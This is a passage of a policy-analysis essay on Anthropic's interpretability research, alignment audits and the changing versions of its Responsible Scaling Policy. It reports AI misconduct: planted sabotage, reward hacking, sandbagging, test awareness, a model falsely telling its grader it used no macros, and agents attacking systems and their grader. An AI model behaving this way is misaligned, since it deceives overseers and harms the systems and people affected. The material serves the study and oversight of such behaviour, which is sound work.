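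Another model gave only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers and behaved normally with everyone else. None of the tools that read the model's internals helped expose this behavior. The agent got the model to write users' messages and discovered the behavior because the invented users kept claiming to work at Anthropic.

An extra tool can make an investigator worse by sending it after false leads. Models steered towards honesty often confessed to faults they did not have, and the agents pursued those. In other runs, the agent failed to use good evidence from the tool. One model cheated on programming tasks by writing the expected test results into its code. A sparse autoencoder gave a strong hint by showing features for the format of programming-contest problems, but the agents kept asking general questions about puzzles and code. A more capable investigator might have followed up the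 hint, so the low scores partly reflect the limits of Haiku 4.5 as an investigator.

Google DeepMind had already made sparse autoencoders a lower priority in 2025 because they did not beat simpler methods on practical tasks. Both results concern one family of tools, and AuditBench came out three months before natural language autoencoders. The closest equivalent in AuditBench was the activation oracle, a model trained to answer questions about another model's activations. The oracle was one of the two best tools that used internals, and it exposed the sceptic of regulation in 14 runs out of 16.

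These results make Anthropic's 2023 phrase, "nearly impossible with other approaches", look too strong for the planted flaws that researchers know how to make. They do not refute the argument behind it, because Anthropic was worried about a model that behaves well in every test, whereas the AuditBench models refuse to confess but still show their behaviour in the right situation. Behavioural tools also failed in an earlier auditing game cited by Sheshadri and colleagues, in which investigators without access to the models' internals could not identify those that deliberately underperformed. The modest success of interpretability here may not carry over to a flaw that develops gradually, because a narrow behaviour added to a finished model tends to leave clear traces inside it.

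Behavioural testing can also do well on cruder targets. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (January 2026), Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues tested a light version of the audit that Anthropic runs before releasing a model. They trained three models to sabotage the company's work and mixed them with two sound ones. An automated tester held about 2,100 conversations with the models, and a researcher then had two hours to decide which were saboteurs. He classified all five correctly. The automated tester alone had exposed only one saboteur, because averaging over thousands of conversations hid the evidence in individual ones. The saboteurs were easier to catch because nobody had trained them to hide, and one wrote in its reasoning that its real goal was to sabotage Anthropic.

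### What interpretability found in Claude models

Anthropic began using mechanistic interpretability in its published safety tests with the *Claude Sonnet 4.5 system card* in 2025, where it helped to explain a suspiciously good result. Fortune (2025) reported that Apollo Research, an outside tester, could not rule out that Sonnet 4.5's low deception rate in its tests was partly due to the model detecting that it was being tested.

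Transformer's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it's being tested* reports that Anthropic found features inside the model for concepts such as "fake or suspicious content". These features had grown stronger during training, and they became active when the model read emails designed to tempt it into blackmail. When researchers suppressed them, the model wrote much less often that it suspected a test, and in some cases it misbehaved more. A LessWrong reviewer, in *Balancing rigor and utility*, reports an increase from 0% to 8%, though this figure is second-hand. The experiment showed that a good score could depend on the model suspecting a test, but it did not expose a hidden motive.

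The same experiment on Claude Opus 4.6 had a smaller effect. thezvi, in *Claude Opus 4.6*, quotes Anthropic's finding that suppression led to "modest increases in certain forms of misaligned behavior", mainly cooperation with harmful instructions and misuse, and had limited effects on other tests. Anthropic offered two explanations. The model may behave worse in real use than its test results suggest. Or it may recognise attempted misuse partly by checking whether the situation is a test, in which case it would run the same check on a real attempt. thezvi thought it should not be hard to find out which is right.

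A model sometimes suspects it is being tested without saying so, and behavioural testing cannot detect that suspicion directly. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used natural language autoencoders to look for it in Opus 4.6. They picked 50 random tokens from each response and counted the response as aware if the description of at least one token indicated that the model thought it was being tested. An automated grader judged the descriptions, and its judgments matched those of two researchers on 97% of the 186 descriptions they checked by hand.

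On 10 of 16 tests, the researchers found signs of awareness in more than 5% of responses, and on 7 of those 10 the model never mentioned a suspicion. The rate was 16% in a test of whether the model would take destructive actions while coding, such as deleting important files, and 26% on SWE-bench Verified, a well-known set of programming problems. The researchers found such signs in fewer than 1% of ordinary conversations that users had agreed to share.

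No one can directly check whether a model believed it was being tested, so the researchers checked whether the measured rate moved in the expected direction. The rate rose when they strengthened the model's internal representation of being tested and fell when they weakened it. Rewriting the test questions to sound more natural generally lowered the rate and never raised it. These results are good evidence that the tool responds to something real, but they don't show that its percentages are accurate, and the researchers advise using the percentages only for comparisons.

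In the blackmail test, Opus 4.6 sometimes wrote that it suspected a test, so the researchers knew which responses contained a suspicion. But the tool detected less awareness than the model had stated. It sampled only fifty tokens from responses thousands of tokens long, and most of those came from elsewhere in the text. Even so, the tokens right beside the written suspicion also produced descriptions with no sign of it.

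Later models seem to recognise tests more easily. In its June 2026 system card for Claude Sonnet 5, Anthropic wrote that the model's internal representations appear "largely able to distinguish evaluations from real usage". The company had seen only modest effects on behaviour, but considered the trend worth watching. If the effects grow, behavioural tests will reveal less about how a model acts in ordinary use, and measurements of whether it recognises a test will matter more.

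### Explaining misbehaviour after it happens

Interpretability has been most useful to Anthropic for finding the cause of odd behavior that somebody had already noticed. Early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian, Arabic or another language. In one case, an interpretability tool's descriptions showed the model fixating on the idea that the user was really a Russian speaker, well before it wrote any Russian. Researchers then suspected that the cause was training examples that paired a question translated into English with an answer left in the original language. They searched the data and found such examples.

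In a second case, automated behavioural tests found that Opus 4.6 sometimes ignored the results of its own tools. In one example, researchers had rigged a calculator to return 492 when the right answer was 491, and the model reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. Descriptions of its activity suggested that it had worked out 491 beforehand and relied on that answer. References to deception appeared only when it gave its answer, so the researchers concluded that it had noticed the discrepancy but had not planned to deceive anyone. A separate technique that traces which features influence an answer supported this account.

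With Claude Mythos Preview, the next flagship model, the internal evidence made the behaviour look worse. During training, the model was told to complete a task without macros, which are small stored programs. It used one anyway and added a line to its script saying it had not. The descriptions suggested that it was thinking about whoever would grade the work and meant the line to mislead them. Its written reasoning mentioned neither the grader nor an intent to mislead. A careful reader of the script could have caught the false statement but would have had to guess its purpose.

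Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos Preview describes two more cases of concealment. In one, the model hid a way around a permission, and in the other it hid its access to the correct answer. The card also has a section on large-scale monitoring of internal activity in training transcripts. Such monitoring could give a warning, because it might flag a transcript that nobody had reason to suspect. Anthropic judged Mythos Preview its best-aligned model by almost every measure it had, but wrote that without further progress its methods "could easily be inadequate" to prevent catastrophic actions by much more advanced systems.

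When Lindsey mentioned the 2026 incidents in which Claude models acted against real people and systems, he presented interpretability as a way to explain them, not as the way anyone had discovered them. Such explanations can still help developers choose a remedy. If a model attacks a system because it believes it is in an exercise, developers need to make its situation clearer to it or stop it from acting on that belief. The problem is more serious if the model knows that the system is real and that it has no permission, and clearer instructions may not solve it. In the system card for Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic reported that the model still sometimes acts recklessly or destructively to achieve a user's goals, and that its internal activity indicates it is aware of transgressing at the time.

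That finding suggests how interpretability could provide a warning. If the awareness appears as a recognisable pattern, a probe that takes little compute could detect it as the model works and stop the action. Developers would first need to know how often the pattern appears when nothing is wrong.

### Help with an investigation and reliable detection

An investigator can use a tool that is usually wrong, as long as its suggestions are quick to check. For the Russian answers, researchers needed one good idea and a search of the training data to confirm it. If the idea had been wrong, they would have lost an afternoon or so. Detection is harder because there may be no odd behaviour to start from, and because the tool has to distinguish sound models from flawed ones.

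The result on the Haiku model shows how much success in the game differs from success in a real audit. If an agent finds the hidden motive in 14% of its runs, and the runs are independent, ten runs have about a 78% chance of producing at least one correct report. A grader who knows the answer can pick out that report in the game, but investigators in a real audit would have ten reports, most of them wrong or inconclusive, and no certainty that any is right. Each report would still give them something to test, which is better than having no idea where to look.

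Neither the game nor AuditBench included a sound model, so neither measured the rate of false accusations. An agent would lose no points for accusing every model of a secret motive, and in AuditBench it could make nine wrong guesses in every run and still win. Treutlein and colleagues did include two sound models, and their auditor accused neither. But with only two models, that result is consistent with a true false-alarm rate of up to about 66%, and the audit tested behavioural methods.

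The measurements of test awareness come closest to detection because the researchers applied the same tool to tests and to ordinary conversations and published both rates, so the two can be compared. Researchers still lack the known cases of deception they would need to make a similar comparison.

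## Interpretability in Anthropic's scaling policy

In September 2023, Anthropic's new Responsible Scaling Policy raised the prospect that the company would need interpretability research before it could release its most powerful models. This gave the research a possible second purpose, since six months earlier Anthropic had described it as a bet on worlds in which alignment is hard. If the company did need the research for a release, it would lose sales if the research failed, which is a firmer reason to fund a team than the hope that its work might prove useful. Whether the policy ever created that reason depends on a few verbs in its text, which Anthropic changed several times.

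### What Anthropic expected at ASL-4 in 2023

Anthropic modelled its AI Safety Levels (ASLs) loosely on American rules for handling dangerous biological materials. It placed Claude 2, its model at the time, at ASL-2. An ASL-3 model would substantially raise the risk of catastrophic misuse or show limited ability to act on its own. Anthropic (2023) offered only "an early guess" at what would define ASL-4. An ASL-4 model might be the main source of national security risk in a field such as cyberattacks, copy itself and avoid shutdown in the real world, or have weights that would greatly help a malicious AI developer.

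Each level came with safeguards, and Anthropic committed to pause scaling or delay releases whenever its ability to build models exceeded its ability to comply with them. *Responsible Capability Scaling*, Anthropic's reply to the British government, called this commitment "perhaps the most notable aspect" of the policy. If the ASL-4 safeguards included a successful examination of the model's internals, and researchers could not yet perform one, the company would have to pause. When it announced the policy, Anthropic presented this pressure as an advantage, since solving safety problems would "unlock further scaling".

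The policy gives "a possible sketch" of the ASL-4 safeguards, which Anthropic had not yet written. Under the sketch, the company would need "sufficient progress" in interpretability, alignment training and model evaluations to make an "affirmative case". In such a case, the developer has to argue, with support, that a model is safe, rather than report that testers found nothing wrong. Anthropic would have to show that its models would not try to undermine its safety measures or cause a large-scale catastrophe. The sketch does not specify how much of the case should come from interpretability, and the company warned that its guesses about higher levels would probably "bear little resemblance to the final version".

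In the announcement, published the same day, Anthropic wrote that ASL-4 "may require" methods that were still unsolved research problems. Its example was using interpretability "to demonstrate mechanistically that a model is unlikely to engage in certain catastrophic behaviors". Six weeks later, in *Dario Amodei’s prepared remarks from the AI Safety Summit*, Amodei (2023) went further, saying it was "likely" that at ASL-4 the company "will require a detailed and precise understanding" of what goes on inside the model.

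The policy mentioned interpretability, the announcement said Anthropic might require it, and chief executive Dario Amodei expected that Anthropic would, but none of the three made it a requirement. The announcement and Amodei also described different achievements. A team could satisfy the announcement's example, but not Amodei's description, by showing that a model is unlikely to do a few specified things while most of the network remains unexplained.

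Amodei also told the summit that interpretability was one of several teams that had needed to "greatly ramp up hiring" to give Anthropic a reasonable chance of having its ASL-3 measures ready in time. This is the clearest sign that Anthropic was already spending money on the research because of the policy. The link to ASL-3 is slightly puzzling, because the ASL-3 measures concern security, expert attempts to misuse the model, monitoring and access, and none of them is an interpretability task. The team may have been preparing for ASL-4, which Anthropic had promised to define before it trained an ASL-3 model, but Amodei did not explain.

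### The versions of 2024 and 2025

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, in effect from 15 October 2024, does not mention interpretability. The company had dropped the sketch of ASL-4 and now tied safeguards to capability thresholds, which are levels of ability that trigger stronger protection. A model would cross one threshold if it could fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher at Anthropic or dramatically speed up AI progress. For such a model, the company expected to require "a strong affirmative case" about the risk of misaligned goals.

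Anthropic removed named methods from much of the policy, so the omission of interpretability does not show that the company had lost faith in the research. It explained in its list of changes that it now preferred to specify outcomes so that it could adapt its safeguards as understanding improved. A month later, on the Lex Fridman Podcast, Amodei said that methods other than interacting with the model would be an important component of ASL-4. He gave interpretability and hidden chains of thought as examples, and said the company was still working on ASL-4. At the summit he had thought a detailed understanding of the model's internals would probably be necessary, but he now presented interpretability as one of several ways to check a model without trusting its answers.

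In March 2025, version 2.1 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) turned the affirmative case from an expectation into a requirement. Under this version, Anthropic "will develop an affirmative case" once a model can replace an entry-level researcher who works remotely, a threshold called AI R&D-4. The case had to identify the most immediate risks from models with misaligned goals and explain how Anthropic had reduced them to acceptable levels. It would describe, "as relevant", evidence on the model's capabilities, "evidence on AI alignment", and mitigations such as monitoring. A finding about a model's features would count as evidence on alignment, but so would a behavioural test, so Anthropic could have met the requirement without looking inside the model.

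The case also required less proof than the one in the 2023 sketch, which was supposed to show that models "will not" attempt certain things. Suppose a developer believes there is a 5% chance that its model has dangerous goals, and that monitoring would stop 90% of harmful attempts. The remaining risk is 0.5%, which the developer might call acceptable without having learned anything about the model's goals. To show that the model will not attempt harm, the developer would have to lower the 5%, which is the part of the problem that interpretability was supposed to address.

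Three weeks after version 2.1 took effect, Amodei published *The Urgency of Interpretability*. He wrote that running brain scans of this kind and turning them into formal tests would likely be a key part of how Anthropic tests and deploys its most capable models, such as those at ASL-4. Anthropic's written rules for ASL-4 did not require the scans, but this did not contradict his statement, because the company had left the details of the ASL-4 standards to "a future update". As in 2023, he described the use of interpretability as an expectation, and he did not say what the company would do if the scans were not ready.

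Version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) followed on 14 May. It still opens by describing a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards. That month the company activated its ASL-3 protections for the first time. In 2023 it had promised to write the ASL-4 measures before it reached ASL-3, but by February 2026, when it replaced the policy, it had given little detail about them. Anthropic could answer that it adopted the ASL-3 protections as a precaution, because it could no longer make a good enough case that the risk was low. Either way, the requirement that Amodei thought likely had not become a rule.

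### How version 3 replaced conditions with goals

Version 3, published in February 2026, separated three things older versions had combined: recommendations for the safety of the whole industry, a commitment to publish Risk Reports assessing the dangers of all Anthropic's models together, and the new Frontier Safety Roadmap, which sets dated goals. Anthropic no longer promised to stop unilaterally whenever its safeguards fell behind.

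The old promise always had exceptions. In 2023 Anthropic allowed for a substantial loosening in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state scaling up recklessly. The following year it added in a footnote that it might lower its required safeguards if another developer was about to pass a threshold without equivalent ones. It would then have to acknowledge the overall level of risk and press the American government to act. Many people still took the policy literally. In the AI Now Institute's *Anthropic loosens safety pledge to compete with its AI peers*, Sarah Myers West, co-executive director of the research organisation, said the policy meant that if the company believed its tools had outstripped its ability to control them, "they would stop building them".

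Anthropic says that it publishes the Roadmap partly to create a "forcing function", a pressure that gets busy people in different departments to work on the same thing. It says the RSP did this for the ASL-3 protections. The employee who led the redrafting, speaking for himself, gave further reasons. He said the company's leaders thought that models might well reach the higher thresholds within two years. He saw no way to protect a model's weights from state-backed attackers by then without pausing development, perhaps for years. Staff could either try approaches that were unlikely to work or keep improving security gradually and hope. He argued that people achieve more when a target is hard but within reach.

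He also thought the threat of a pause distorted Anthropic's judgement of risk. Declaring that a model had crossed a high threshold could have badly damaged the company, so it was under enormous pressure to find that the model had not, though he did not believe it had made unreasonable calls. His third reason was that a developer may spend a long time unable to show that its models are safe or to convince anyone else that they are dangerous. A pause during that time might look like a false alarm and let less careful rivals take the lead.

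The third reason bears on interpretability, though he did not spell this out. A tool that could prove a model deceptive, or come close to proving it sound, would shorten this period in either case. Anthropic funded interpretability research in 2023 partly in the hope of such proof. The employee wrote that much alignment research is exploratory and might leave developers with only an educated guess about the level of risk. That is a sensible reason not to let a company's survival depend on a scientific result arriving on time. If he is right, the company could also reach very powerful models without the evidence it hoped for in 2023.

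Most of the objections to version 3 concern trust. A policy flexible enough to let a company do the right thing also lets it do nothing, and no rule in version 3 requires a Roadmap to be ambitious. The first company to drop such a promise may encourage others to drop theirs. Regulators may not take safety recommendations seriously if the company making them does not plan to follow them alone. The employee anticipated these objections and replied that outsiders can compare companies' Roadmaps, and that regulators would be right to conclude that they cannot leave safety to voluntary promises. He also did not believe that any leading AI company would have paused for long because of a policy like this. If he is right, dropping the promise mattered less than its critics thought, but Anthropic had let people rely on it for more than two years. He accepted that the company was responsible for giving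 the impression that they could.

Anthropic had never written a rule that made a model's release depend on examining the model's internals. Under the policy's old structure, it could have added one to the ASL-4 standard, and failing to meet it would have delayed the model. Under version 3, which removed that possibility, Anthropic must publish an update if it misses an interpretability goal.

### Interpretability in the first Risk Report

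Anthropic's February *Risk Report* (2026), the first under the new policy, covers much the same ground as an affirmative case would have. Its chapter on sabotage argues that Claude Opus 4.6, then the company's most capable model, was very unlikely to be able to hide misaligned goals from its testers. Anthropic wrote that it did not understand its models' internal states well enough to settle the question by studying the model in isolation. It compared this to neuroscience, which cannot yet rule out that a person is lying, and said it had to rely on several kinds of evidence that point the same way.

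Some of the most important evidence was that Opus 4.6 was not capable enough to conceal a hidden goal. It still made careless mistakes, such as deleting files by accident. In a test that told it to complete a side task secretly while appearing to work only on its main task, it succeeded 18% of the time when a monitor could read its reasoning. Anthropic concluded that a model with a hidden goal and this level of skill would almost certainly reveal it. This reasoning is sound for a model that makes such mistakes, but it weakens as models become more capable. Anthropic would then need stronger evidence from other sources, including the model's internals.

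Interpretability contributed to the case in two ways. Researchers ran most of their important evaluations both with and without suppressing the model's suspicion of being tested. Interpretability researchers also spent several person-weeks on an open-ended search for problems. Anthropic judged it "likely, though not certain" that this search would have caught misaligned goals that were active in many situations, but did not think it would catch goals that appear only in situations nobody had studied. This estimate is more specific than anything about interpretability in the earlier policies, though Anthropic gave no detection rate to support it.

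The research was therefore useful to the company's safety case but not decisive, and it fell well short of the "detailed and precise understanding" that Amodei had expected to need at ASL-4. Anthropic did not consider Opus 4.6 to be at that level. None of the 16 employees it surveyed thought that better tooling could turn the model into a replacement for an entry-level researcher within three months. But Anthropic called the case for ruling out that level "more tenuous than for any previous model" and thought it highly probable that models could cross the threshold in the near future. When Anthropic replaced the policy, it was close to having to make the affirmative case that version 2.1 required.

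### "Upholding Claude's Constitution"

The interpretability goal on the Roadmap was part of a larger goal about Claude's Constitution, the public document that explains what kind of entity Anthropic wants Claude to be and which principles it should follow. Anthropic set the goal on 19 February 2026 with a target date of 1 October. It promised to update the public text within 90 days of relevant changes to the internal version, and to check a representative sample of its later training data and rewards for serious conflicts with the document. The company had "moderate confidence" in this half of the goal.

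The other half concerned alignment assessments, the examinations of a model's behaviour and tendencies that Anthropic reports in its system cards. Anthropic would complete one before publicly releasing any model significantly more capable than those in its previous Risk Report. Some internal models would also need one within a reasonable time, but the officer in charge of the RSP could let staff use a model before its assessment was finished. Anthropic said it would use interpretability and other techniques. It would also "thoroughly red-team" its arguments, or search hard for flaws in them, probably by running its assessment on model organisms designed to evade it.

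Anthropic said it "will aim to use interpretability" in a way that "produces meaningful signal beyond behavioral methods alone". It promised to use interpretability in the assessments ("will ensure"), but only aimed to learn something extra from it. The company had high confidence in the parts of this half that did not involve interpretability and moderate confidence in those that did. The difference reflected its warning that interpretability work might not be finished before a model's first release. It did not say whether it would delay the release in that case.

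On 10 July Anthropic edited the goal to clarify when it had to update the public Constitution. It left the wording on interpretability unchanged.

"Signal beyond behavioral methods" can have an exact meaning. Let M stand for the model being misaligned, B for the results of the behavioural tests and I for the results from inside the model. Interpretability adds signal if

P(M | B, I) ≠ P(M | B),

that is, if someone who already knows the behavioural results should change their estimate after seeing the internal ones. Suppose the behavioural tests leave a 5% chance that the model is deceptive. An internal test that catches 60% of deceptive models and wrongly flags 5% of sound ones would raise this to about 39% if it flagged the model and lower it to about 2% if it did not. A much weaker test, which catches only 10% and has the same rate of false alarms, would move the estimate to about 9.5%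 or 4.7%. Both add signal by the formula. Whether the second adds "meaningful" signal depends on a threshold that Anthropic did not set.

### The five questions

This goal answers more of the five questions than the 2027 goal does. It measures what interpretability adds to behavioural methods, so rediscovering what ordinary tests had found doesn't count. Its target date is a single day. Anthropic also said it would publish the evidence in its system cards or Risk Reports, and it stated its confidence, so readers knew in advance that it considered failure a real possibility. Meeting the goal also doesn't require knowing how much is left to find, because an investigator can show that a tool found something new without that information.

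The goal leaves open what level counts as success and who decides. One useful hint in one system card could be meaningful signal, or Anthropic might have wanted a consistent advantage across several models. The goal did not depend on an outside judge, and the company did not appoint one. Version 3 moves towards outside review of Risk Reports, which could supply a judge in future.

Anthropic's red-teaming goal set a level of success against which the result could be checked: matching its bug bounty at finding jailbreaks. Anthropic later reported that it had run its automated system on the same 8 bounty questions and 3 generations of classifiers as the human participants, for a total of 24 comparisons. The system beat the best human entry in 23 and matched it in the other. It took one or two days, while the bounties had taken weeks or months.

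Even this result does not perfectly match its goal, because the goal covered both chemical and biological weapons and the comparison used only the biological classifiers. Anthropic had also not yet published the fuller account it planned. Still, a sceptic knows what evidence to ask for, and a score of 10 out of 24 would clearly have been a failure, whereas no result for the interpretability goal would have been as clear.

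### The retirement of the goal

On 19 October 2026, eighteen days after the target date, Anthropic removed the whole Constitution goal from the Roadmap and marked it "retired". On the same day, it listed the red-teaming goal and a set of experimental security projects as "completed".

| Part of the goal, February 2026 | Stated confidence | Anthropic's account, October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the public Constitution up to date | Moderate | Done, and the company plans to continue |
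| Check a sample of training data and rewards against it | Moderate | Done at first; no longer routine, because it found nothing that other reviews had missed |
| Assess models' alignment and publish the results | High | Reported for all assessed models |
| Get meaningful signal from interpretability beyond behavioural methods | Moderate | Interpretability is "an important part" of the assessments, with evidence in all recent system cards; no statement on whether it met the standard |
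| Thoroughly red-team the alignment arguments | High | Done with model organisms, but less extensively than intended |

In the row on interpretability, Anthropic's February goal was to learn something that behavioural methods would not have revealed. In October it reported how widely it used the tools, which does not show whether it met that goal. Anthropic also did not say whether the interpretability work had ever finished too late for a release, the one difficulty it had predicted.

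Anthropic could probably have claimed success on a loose reading of the goal. Its researchers had used evidence from inside the model to find that Opus 4.6 sometimes suspected it was being tested when its written answers gave no sign of this. On a strict reading, the company would have needed to show that assessments with interpretability beat equally thorough ones without it. The note contains no such comparison, so readers cannot tell whether Anthropic succeeded, failed or never measured the difference. The status "retired" suggests that Anthropic did not consider the whole goal complete, but the admitted shortfall in red-teaming is enough to explain that.

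That shortfall is surprising because red-teaming was among the parts in which the company had high confidence. It also limits what anyone can conclude about interpretability, because testers can check it best against planted flaws. The February Risk Report describes an exercise in which an automated behavioural audit identified 7 out of 10 planted quirks. One of the three it missed was a habit of quietly underperforming on research, the kind of failure that matters most for sabotage. Only one of Anthropic's major exercises, the original auditing game with Claude Haiku 3.5, used a model that researchers had worked hard to make difficult to catch. At that point, Anthropic had not fully repeated the exercises with its newest tools or with flawed versions of its most capable models.

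Anthropic said it retired the interpretability goal because it wanted to spend more time "reflecting on which goals are most effective for alignment", and it promised to publish more of its thinking. In the Roadmap, the company says it will "strive to avoid" making goals less ambitious "because we simply can't execute". Retiring the goal might have broken this soft rule if the company had failed to carry out the work, but not if it had changed its mind about which goals are useful. Outsiders cannot tell which happened, because the company did not report whether it had met the standard.

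Anthropic had good grounds for dropping one part of the goal. It checked a sample of its training data and caught nothing new, got the same result with a second sample, and no longer does the check routinely. A company should do this when a safety measure adds nothing to the ones it has. The February goal also included the question of whether interpretability adds anything to existing measures, and Anthropic published an answer to that question for the training data check.

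After the retirement, the Roadmap contained dated goals for security, safeguards, internal monitoring and policy, but none for alignment. Anthropic still expects to be "consistently implementing systematic alignment audits" by the time its systems can fully automate the work of large teams of top researchers. It thinks such automation is plausible as soon as early 2027. The expectation about audits does not mention interpretability, and Anthropic could meet it with behavioural audits alone, as it could have met the 2025 requirement for an affirmative case.

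## Arguments addressed to governments, competitors and customers

In *The Urgency of Interpretability*, Amodei asked governments to restrict chip exports to China and require some disclosure from AI developers, and he asked rival companies to spend more on interpretability research. Anthropic can set and retire its own research goals, but whether his reasons hold up depends on how those governments, companies and their customers behave.

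### A race, and a plan to buy time

In April 2025 Amodei described "a race between interpretability and model intelligence". He feared that powerful AI could arrive in 2026 or 2027, years before he expected interpretability to mature. He expected such systems to be central to the economy and national security and to act with great autonomy, so he considered it "basically unacceptable" for people to have no idea how they work.

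He wanted more people to work on the problem. He urged Google DeepMind and OpenAI to give it more resources, and told academics that much of the research needs little computing power. He was concerned by reports that ICML, a leading machine learning conference, had rejected a popular interpretability workshop for what seemed to be pretexts. He also wanted governments to buy time, through a chain of steps:

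1. The United States and its allies restrict sales of advanced chips to China and enforce the restrictions well.
2. This gives democracies a lead of one or two years in AI.
3. As they approach powerful AI, they slow down and "spend" part of the lead on making interpretability more dependable.
4. They still reach powerful AI before China does, with models they can examine.

Amodei did not explain how he got from the restrictions to a lead of one or two years, and it is unclear whether such a lead would be long enough. On the earlier reading of his "strong" bet, the chance of having a reliable diagnostic by the end of 2027 is about 35%. If democracies have a one-year lead and spend half of it, the chance rises to 40%. If they have a two-year lead and spend all of it, it rises to 53%, but China has caught up. Amodei could fairly reply that the race is not all or nothing, because every advance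 in interpretability makes a good outcome more likely. But on these numbers, his plan would often produce powerful AI before a reliable diagnostic.

Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, made a similar objection on behalf of the AI Futures Project, a group that studies how AI might develop. He argues that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, and that the American lead over China is "nowhere near that long". He wants the United States to pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that it is serious, and then try hard to negotiate an international slowdown. Lifland's standard is high confidence that superintelligent AI is aligned. This is much harder to achieve than a scan that finds most problems, so a lead long enough to develop the scan could still be far too short to meet his standard.

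### Whether companies would slow down

Even a long lead over China would be useless unless companies used it to slow down. In a footnote, Amodei wrote that he was "quite skeptical" of any slowdown, even among companies in democratic countries, because AI is worth so much money. He compared the attempt to stopping a freight train with a toe. Export controls might give the United States a lead, but they don't reduce competition between American companies. A company that slowed down alone could lose its customers to an American rival long before China caught up. The 2025 essay includes no proposal for getting companies to slow down together.

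In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Amodei proposed that companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. He noted that some useful forms of coordination are legally difficult and would need government support. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that the heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind soon expressed support. President Trump rejected the proposal, saying that "whoever wins AI wins", and the Chinese newspaper Global Times called it an attempt to curb China's AI development. The White House did set up a hotline with China for reporting incidents and issue an accord that recommends embedded evaluators, smaller steps that Amodei welcomed in November.

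Anthropic has held back a valuable product at least once. In a reply to the critic Nathan Calvin, which thezvi reprinted, Amodei wrote that the company had Mythos-class models in February 2026 but did not release them generally until June, when it had stronger safeguards against cyberattacks. He thought Anthropic had probably lost much of a lead of several months as a result. The delay is limited evidence against the freight-train comparison, because Anthropic used the time to build cyber safeguards and let selected partners repair their defences, not to improve interpretability. A company can also delay a release while its researchers work on the next model at full speed.

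The company's plans for growth are less encouraging. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thezvi reviewed the prospectus that Anthropic published on 26 October 2026, before its planned stock market listing. On thezvi's reading, Anthropic will accept embedded evaluators whatever its rivals do, but will pace its development only if the whole industry does. Its business plan centres on having AI build better AI, and it claims that it will otherwise lose to competitors. In September, Amodei had named the danger of AI building better AI as his first reason for slowing down. In November he acknowledged that leading the field "also accelerates the field", and said Anthropic had tried for six years to manage this tension. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi wrote more bluntly that Anthropic is racing to superintelligence to set a good example on the way, and so encourages others to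 race too.

The call for export controls is the part of the argument that has changed least. Amodei repeated it in January 2026 in *The Adolescence of Technology*. UIC Law Library's *Navigating the Anthropic CEO’s Technological Adolescence* describes the essay as combining "model neuroscience", meaning mechanistic interpretability, with calls for export controls and transparency legislation. In *On The Adolescence of Technology*, thezvi found the essay "entirely consistent with his previous statements". The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* reports that in September Amodei extended the argument to chipmaking equipment, protection against the theft of models, and action against rivals who train their own models on Claude's outputs without permission.

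His view of slowing down changed much more. The 2025 essay opens by claiming that people can't stop AI development but can steer it. In November 2026 he wrote that they need to steer it and also "slow down enough to navigate it safely". Interpretability, which had been the main purpose of the extra time, was by then one of four.

Amodei explained the change by saying that a pause made little sense in 2023, because nobody could have said how to use the time. Models were then too weak to deceive people or carry out cyberattacks, he argued, so studying their alignment was like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. This may be right about studying misbehaviour, but it is less convincing for interpretability, where two extra years would have helped even in 2023. Olah thought that year that the field's central obstacle could be studied without much computing power, and by 2025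 Amodei was warning that AI had got ahead of the research.

### The search for a smoking gun

In the same footnote, Amodei wrote that a slowdown would be "just barely possible" if truly compelling evidence emerged that autonomous AI is dangerous, though he did not think such evidence existed in April 2025. Some people found the theoretical arguments that training might produce deceitful or power-hungry models thoroughly compelling, while others found them "laughably unconvincing", and he sympathised with both. He thought interpretability was the most likely way to find such evidence, a "smoking gun", and gave this as another reason to invest in it.

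Combined with the race argument, this reasoning is nearly circular. Interpretability needs time to mature, but companies will not slow down without compelling evidence, and that evidence is most likely to come from interpretability. The plan can still work if researchers find something striking with immature tools, since one clear finding might be enough to persuade companies.

In 2023, Anthropic had similarly planned to "sound the alarm" if it found that safety techniques do not work. Amodei's 2025 condition is easier to meet because the evidence would have to show only that autonomous AI is dangerous, which could be true even if the danger has a remedy. The response would be a slowdown.

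In 2026, evidence from outside interpretability persuaded people of AI's risks first. In June Amodei wrote in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that the evidence of AI's power and risks had become "undeniable". His main example was Claude Mythos Preview, whose capabilities had shown that frontier models could threaten banks and critical infrastructure through cyberattacks. By September he had a second example: OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The agents attacked targets nobody had assigned them and tried to hack the system that was grading them. thezvi wrote in *The Pacing of the Frontier* that many people had become "far more alarmed" as they learned more about the incident. Amodei called for a slowdown, and the leaders of rival companies supported him, because of what AI systems had visibly done.

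This counts against his prediction about where persuasive evidence would come from. Internal evidence can still be useful, because the cause of an incident can be disputed. After Claude models broke into real systems during tests, Anthropic told Congress in a letter that the incidents were "best understood as a consequence of the misconfiguration, rather than evidence of misaligned goals". It later backed away from the letter, and Amodei conceded that the company could have handled the matter better. The same logs can be used to support either explanation, misconfiguration or misaligned goals, and a reliable reading of the model's internal activity could help decide between them.

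Evidence from interpretability might persuade fewer people than the break-in at Hugging Face did. Hugging Face could show that somebody had attacked its systems, and a legislator needs no special training to understand that. A feature for deception means something only because specialists have labelled it, and most of the specialists who label Claude's features work for Anthropic. An opponent of regulation could say they had misread it, and would sometimes be right. Interpretability is therefore more likely to help explain a case that has already alarmed people than to alarm them in the first place. Trump also refused a slowdown after the incidents had become public, which suggests that a lack of evidence was not the only obstacle.

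### Explanations as something to sell

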